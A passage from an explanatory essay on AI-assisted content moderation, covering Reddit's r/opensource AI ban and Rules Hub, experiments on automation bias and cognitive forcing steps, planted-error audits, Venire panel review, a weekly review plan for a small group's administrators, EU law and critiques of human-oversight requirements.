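Delegation is limited by how well volunteers can write down what they want. Abonizio and colleagues ask whether a model should follow a community's published rules or the norms its moderators actually apply. They suggest that tools should allow planned exceptions and temporary overrides. These would cover a weekly self-promotion day, but not an exception nobody had thought of.

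One disputed rule on the subreddit r/opensource would be especially hard to automate. In October 2026 the subreddit's moderators banned projects that use AI, come from AI or are intended for it. According to Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026), someone asked how they would distinguish software written largely by AI from software whose author had used a language model only to check for bugs. The moderator who had announced the policy replied that there was no "objective" way to implement it and that the rule left removals to moderators' discretion. A language model could still apply the text of the rule, but it would have to set a boundary that the moderator had deliberately left open.

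A team can respond by automating only the rules that suit software. The r/opensource policy also requires an approved open-source licence and an account at least a year old, both of which a program could check. At Mod World, Huffman instead proposed using conventional automated rules for precise requirements and AI for routine cases that depend on context, leaving moderators more time for judgement and appeals. His plan would give AI some of the cases that the WhatsApp administrators wanted to keep, so the disagreement is partly about whether a model can now interpret context well enough.

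Human moderators do not always consider context either. One developer told r/opensource that a package they had maintained for nine years without AI no longer qualified because it had no other contributors. Under the new policy, people who try to post and then ask for an exception are permanently banned. The moderators explained this rule by estimating that they would otherwise receive 20 such requests a day. Volunteers wrote the policy themselves, apparently without AI, and seem to have closed off appeals because they were short of time.

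The same case raises a problem about accountability. Another r/opensource moderator disagreed with part of the policy and said they had learned of the changes from notifications. In practice, a single volunteer may set the rules for the whole team. If software enforced those rules, it could act on thousands of posts before the other moderators had discussed the policy. That could do much more damage than an administrator deleting one message on her own.

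Writing rules in plain language should at least let more of the team read them. But nobody can be sure how a model will interpret a prose rule, whereas a moderator who understands the code of a keyword rule can work out exactly which posts it will catch. A new version of the model may also treat the same posts differently even though the moderators have not changed the rule. The moderators would still be answerable to their members for a change that the company made.

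Supporters can reply that a propose-only design often provides accountability in name only, because an administrator can approve a deletion after a four-second glance without really judging it. Under delegation, members can question a public rule, and moderators can examine the logs. This argument depends on members finding out about removals. According to Releasebot, Reddit began testing automatic notices in October 2026 for authors whose posts moderators had removed by hand without giving a reason. The test excluded removals by Automoderator. Moderators can write a message into an Automoderator rule, but where they have not, people whose posts were removed without any person reading them may be the least likely to find out.

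A team could still hand over more to AI than it first intended, or the company could do so on its behalf. While Reddit was developing Post Guidance, Huffman described AI moderation as an aid to human moderators, according to 9to5Mac. In March 2026, Reddit introduced AI-suggested removal reasons, which help a moderator explain a decision (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Five months later, Rules Hub could remove posts by itself. In its September changelog, Reddit added that some rules "previously turned off may now be enabled" as the model improved, and promised to contact affected communities first. The wording does not make clear whether Reddit or the moderators would switch those rules on.

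This expansion has limits. According to IBTimes UK, a Reddit spokesperson said that Rules Hub would remain optional for new communities and that the company would not abruptly remove existing tools. Moderators can also keep every rule on the queue setting. But Reddit intends to move enforcement away from Automoderator, and it plans to end remaining public access to its data interface in March 2027. Bots that volunteers run themselves will have to move to the company's developer platform, which will make teams more dependent on Reddit for any alternative.

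Expectations have also changed outside Reddit. In 2020, the digital-rights group EFF called for automated moderation to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal (York and McSherry, 2026). York and McSherry, of EFF, no longer expect it to be temporary, as their title, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, indicates.

Volunteers may also widen the AI's role themselves, for reasonable-looking reasons. Suppose a team keeps Rules Hub on the queue setting for three months and overrules only one flag in 100. It might conclude that the model is accurate enough to remove posts alone. If reviewers never reject a correct flag, that record could come from an AI that is wrong 1 per cent of the time and reviewers who catch every mistake, or from an AI that is wrong 20 per cent of the time and reviewers who catch only one mistake in 20. The team can't tell which from its record of approvals, and in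 the second case switching to automatic removal would entrench a poor system.

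## Review procedures that keep the decision with the administrator

A team that wants its administrators to keep making the decisions needs a review procedure that makes mistakes in the AI's drafts easier to notice, and a way to check whether reviewers notice them. Nearly all the experiments on this were done outside moderation.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

An administrator who reads the report on Arjun before the chat will have the word "hostile" in mind when she reads the chat. If she reads the chat and forms her own view first, she can compare that view with the report. Researchers call a step that interrupts quick acceptance in this way a cognitive forcing function.

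*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, or worked without AI.

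| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| With a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time instead of 72. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a 30-second delay.

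Participants also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they were using a design they liked and trusted more. Paid participants will put up with an irritating step for 15 minutes, but a volunteer who finds it tedious can stop doing it.

Later experiments raise the separate question of whether people keep a good first judgement after seeing the AI's view. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate the probability that a defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66 per cent got it right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first.

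The first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43 per cent then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34 per cent in the group that had seen the assessment from the start. Only ten of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's answer. Another 32 gave the right one, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". When Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases, the order again made no significant difference to the answers people gave after seeing the AI's assessment.

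An administrator could compromise in the same way. She might decide that Arjun was joking, then read in the report that he sent 12 hostile messages, and send him a gentle reminder just in case.

Professionals may do the opposite. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output rarely revised it. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a diagnosis first took them no longer, but radiologists have to look at the X-ray anyway. An administrator who would otherwise read only the report would have to read the conversation as well.

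Forcing steps do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. Deciding first therefore seems useful mainly because it records the administrator's unaided judgement. If the AI's recommendation then differs from hers, she can pass the case to someone else instead of deferring to the AI or insisting on her own decision. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, in which the person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee examines any discrepancy.

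### Making suggestions easy to check

Reviewers may accept a wrong suggestion because checking it takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh that effort against what they gain by being right. They tested this using mazes with four exits, only one of which led out. An AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, some saw its path drawn on the maze, and some got written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

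In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if they could see the path drawn. In smaller mazes the drawn path made no clear difference, perhaps because people could solve those easily. Written directions were no better than an answer alone in mazes of any size. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the rest of the path change colour after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, a less dependable reward, made no clear difference.

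To check the AI-drafted report about Arjun, the administrator has to find 12 messages in the chat and work out what was going on around them. A better screen would show the report beside those messages in their original place in the chat, along with Vikram's 15 replies. This would take her little effort, but it requires access to messages that members may not have agreed to share.

The comparison with mazes holds only partly, because anyone can see a line crossing a wall, but nothing on the screen marks where a model misread a joke. Showing the administrator the conversation should help most with spotting missing context and wrong names, and less with deciding whether sarcasm about a councillor counts as campaigning.

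The wording of the AI's advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions remained unbiased.

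This is a reason to leave "Suggested response: warn Arjun privately" out of the report, at least until the administrator has decided. The description would also have to be factual, such as "12 messages containing insults, 15 replies", because "hostile" is already a judgment. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the related criticism that forcing steps still explain only the machine's decision. For the joke about the councillor, an assistant could instead list the evidence for campaigning and for a complaint about water, without recommending either interpretation.

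Rejecting a suggestion should also take no more work than accepting it. In the emissions experiment, people who had to type a correction made fewer corrections. RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, has a similar imbalance. Agudo and colleagues report that an official who changes its estimate needs a second person to validate the change. They also cite figures showing that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The figures do not show that the extra step discourages disagreement, and a high-risk label does not mean that a prisoner will certainly reoffend. But requiring an extra step to disagree would be a poor model for a moderation tool.

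A moderation screen could offer "remove" and "leave up" as equal buttons, with neither selected in advance, and ask for a reason for both or for neither. A group that worries most about wrongful bans could make banning take more effort by asking for a reason only for bans.

### Planted errors and unflagged messages

Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes may achieve little by itself. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified images by whether they contained mostly dark or mostly light cells. On images where a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people warned about errors made mistakes 32 per cent of the time, and people who weren't warned 35 per cent. People working unaided made mistakes 4 per cent of the time. The warned group did better in a later phase, getting 15 per cent of such images wrong compared with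 24 per cent for the unwarned group.

A team can find out how its reviewers behave by planting errors among the real suggestions, as researchers routinely do. In *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (2024), two of every ten pieces of AI advice about deceptive reviews were deliberately wrong. The case for volunteer teams doing the same rests largely on judgement.

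One administrator in the neighbourhood group could plant an error by taking a harmless old message, writing a report that attributes it to the wrong person or cites a rule the group doesn't have, and adding the report to her colleague's list. She must make sure that nothing happens to the member if her colleague accepts the report. The administrators should agree to the practice beforehand, since an unannounced test could feel like a trap. Knowing about the tests may make them check more carefully, which is partly the aim, but the results may then overstate how careful they would be without the tests.

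A test with only a few planted errors can show that a team's catch rate is very low, but it can't measure the rate precisely. If the team catches ten out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. The method also works better for factual mistakes than for questions of interpretation.

Planted errors in the list of flags cannot expose errors of omission. Somebody has to read messages the AI did not flag to find those. The neighbourhood group's system, with its threshold at 0.8, misses eight violations among 985 unflagged messages a week. A random sample of 50 would take about four minutes to read at five seconds a message, but two times out of three it would contain none of the eight.

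A targeted sample does much better. When the group lowered the threshold to 0.5, the system flagged another 45 messages, and an administrator who read just those would find six of the eight missed violations. The other two scored below 0.5, perhaps because they used an insult the model did not detect, so reading messages near the threshold would not reveal them. An administrator might find them through members' complaints or by occasionally reading an ordinary stretch of conversation.

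The order of the work may matter too. An administrator could read her sample before she opens any flags, so that they do not influence where she looks. The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study who started with the AI's suggestions worked in the opposite order. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading the sample first helps.

### Sending disputed cases to several moderators

A careful reviewer can still decide differently from the rest of her team. Having several moderators vote on the same case as a panel can address this, but no volunteer team has time to do that for every case. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tries to identify the cases that merit a panel.

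Venire adds panel review to Reddit's moderation queue. A language model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator on the team would rule on a comment. It recommends a panel when it predicts that the team would split, or that most of the others would disagree with a decision a moderator has just made. Any moderator can also start a panel. The case stays in the queue until a set number of people have voted. Moderators can't see the others' votes before casting their own, which is another form of deciding first, used here to protect them from one another's influence.

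Koshy and colleagues first tested the approach by simulation, using a public collection of comments that five people had each rated for toxicity. A random rater made the first decision. In cases sent to a panel, a second rater gave an opinion and a third broke any tie. Sending just over 30 per cent of comments to panels produced nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. For 100 comments, that takes 130 to 160 readings, compared with 200 to 300 if every comment goes to a panel.

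In the second, more realistic test, crowdworkers applied the rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a debating subreddit, to real comments from its queue. The results were less favourable, with about 60 per cent of the comments having to go to panels to get the same benefit. The model predicted disagreement correctly 62 per cent of the time, about as well as the human raters.

In both tests, the best strategy was to call a panel when the first decision differed from the majority view the model predicted. Choosing the most divisive comments for review exposed disagreement but did little to improve consistency, because another opinion on an evenly split case is almost as likely to favour the minority as the majority. Consistency here meant agreement with most raters, and the majority could have been wrong.

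Six Reddit moderators then tried the tool for about 20 minutes each, pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. Five considered the predictions when deciding whether to start a panel. Three said the predictions did not change their view of a comment, and two tried to reach a decision before looking at them. But one said that when they were unsure and the model was confident, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". Four took a prediction that matched their view as a reason not to call a panel. If both were wrong, the moderator would be less likely to consult the colleagues who might have corrected the mistake.

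Koshy and colleagues did not deploy Venire in a working community. In earlier interviews, five of eight moderators worried about the extra work, and three about delay. One, who had a full-time job and a child, said that building consensus was not always worth it. Training data is another obstacle for small groups. The researchers trained the final version on 3,369 past decisions, and at 15 flags a week, the neighbourhood group would need more than four years to produce that many. Its three administrators would do better to ask each other when they hesitate, with the one who asks withholding her opinion until the other has decided.

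### Telling real review from approval by habit

Counting how often a reviewer overrules the AI can reveal someone who approves everything, but it can't distinguish careful review from random rejection. Suppose that 20 of 100 suggestions are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 20. Another rejects 20 at random and catches about four of the mistakes. Both overrule the AI 20 per cent of the time.

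| | Rejects the 20 wrong ones | Rejects 20 at random | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions overruled | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Mistakes caught | 20 | About 4 | 0 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 0 | About 16 | 0 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 100 | About 68 | 80 |

The reviewer who decides at random looks as diligent as the perfect reviewer but does worse than the one who never reads anything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) therefore counts "corrective" overrides, which reject wrong advice, separately from "detrimental" overrides, which reject correct advice.

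To tell a perfect reviewer from a random one, the team needs a second judgement. A colleague could take ten suggestions that the reviewer rejected and ten that she accepted, and decide each one without seeing the AI's view or the reviewer's decision. A colleague who judges well will agree with all ten of the perfect reviewer's rejections but only about two of the random reviewer's. The accepted suggestions are less useful for this comparison. About one in five of those the random reviewer accepted would be mistakes, but a sample of ten would still contain no mistakes about one time in 11.

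The colleague may miss the same errors as the reviewer, and some of their differences will be reasonable disagreements about a rule, which are still worth discussing. Review time is a poorer guide than these differences, as the emissions experiment suggested.

If reviewers record a decision before they see the AI's view, the team can also look at the cases in which they changed their minds. If a reviewer often switches to the AI's view and a colleague usually prefers her first decision, she is deferring to the AI. A reviewer who never switches may not be reading the AI's reports, and if so, the group could stop producing them.

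### An hour a week for three administrators

Suppose the neighbourhood group has three administrators who can spare an hour a week between them, and an assistant that only proposes actions. With the threshold at 0.8, the assistant produces 15 flags a week. The administrators take turns on duty, and the two who are off duty act as checkers.

| Step | Minutes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The duty administrator reads about 50 consecutive messages before opening any flags | 4 | Evidence that people overlook what AI does not mark; the method and amount are judgement |
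| She reads each flagged message in its conversation, records a decision, then opens the AI's report | 30 | Mixed evidence for deciding first; maze experiments for easy checking |
| A second administrator decides about four doubtful or serious cases without seeing any earlier opinion | 8 | Venire's simulations and Agudo and colleagues' recommendation; the choice of cases is judgement |
| A checker judges two accepted and two rejected suggestions again | 8 | Arithmetic; nobody has tested it on volunteers |
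| A checker prepares two planted errors and the duty administrator reviews them | 8 | Common in experiments; its use here is judgement |

This comes to 58 minutes. A case is doubtful if the duty administrator hesitates or disagrees with the AI, and serious if she might warn or remove a member. If the two administrators disagree, the third decides. Threats and home addresses cannot wait for a weekly session, so whoever sees one first should delete it and tell the others afterwards. That exception is also a matter of judgement.

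The assistant would have to hide its report until the duty administrator had recorded her decision, and let a colleague add test cases to the list. If it could not, a colleague could forward the flagged conversations and hold back the reports, but this would take more of the hour.

After ten weeks, the team would have 20 planted errors, 20 rejected suggestions, 20 accepted ones and 500 ordinary messages to review together. The team could agree in advance to stop using the assistant for the rules that cause the most trouble, or to switch it off, if they catch fewer than half of the planted errors. These numbers are too small to rank the three administrators, and ranking them would be unkind.

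No one has tested this combination of steps, and it is feasible only because there are few flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the administrators would need two hours just to read the 60 flagged messages in context. At 0.8, they still depend on members to report what the assistant misses. In the community with 575 flags a week, the volunteers would have to find more people, check less carefully or let software handle some of the rules.

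### What EU law requires

Two European laws have provisions on human involvement that seem to fit this problem, but neither places a duty on the administrator of a private group. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act covers complaints against a platform's decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. The platform must have qualified staff supervise how it decides these complaints, and may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule applies only to the appeal, so software may still make the first decision.

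The duty applies to companies that run online platforms, though most small firms are exempt. It does not cover private messaging groups, because an online platform in this sense makes content available to the public. On Reddit, the duty belongs to the company, not the volunteers. It is less clear whether it counts as a decision by the platform when volunteers remove content under rules they wrote themselves.

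Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias, and can disregard or reverse that output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education and law enforcement, but not ordinary content moderation. Its obligations for users apply to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional capacity. The administrators could still follow the same approach, though warnings alone did little to help participants in the cell-classification experiment.

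### Responsibility without control

Some critics doubt that such requirements protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the supervising the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe and let the agencies and vendors behind them avoid responsibility. Drawing on his work, Agudo and colleagues add that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

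Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

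The administrator who approved the warning to Arjun fits this description. A company built the model, designed the report's layout and wrote the word "hostile". She had 30 seconds to decide and a button to press. When Arjun complains, he will complain to her, and the company can truthfully reply that a person made the decision. The company also pays nothing for this safeguard, because she is a volunteer.

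One reply is that volunteers often have more control than the officials Green had in mind. The neighbourhood group can turn its assistant off, raise the threshold or stop using it for political posts, whereas a benefits officer usually cannot switch off the system her agency bought. This reply is weaker on Reddit, where the company decides how the model works and may withdraw the alternatives.

Removing the person also does not solve the problem. If the AI had sent the warning on its own, Arjun might still have blamed the administrators, and nobody would have had the chance to stop it. An apology from the person who made the decision may be worth something to him, even if she is no more accurate than the software. Agudo and colleagues, who share many of Green's doubts, explicitly say they are not arguing for full automation.

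Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, not simply to remove the people overseeing it. He also wants them to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. A volunteer team could gather some of this evidence through planted errors and second judgements, but three people with an hour a week cannot gather much. Only the company that makes the assistant can test it on thousands of reviewers. If the company advertises human review as a safeguard, it would be fair to ask it to publish how many of its AI's mistakes those reviewers catch.
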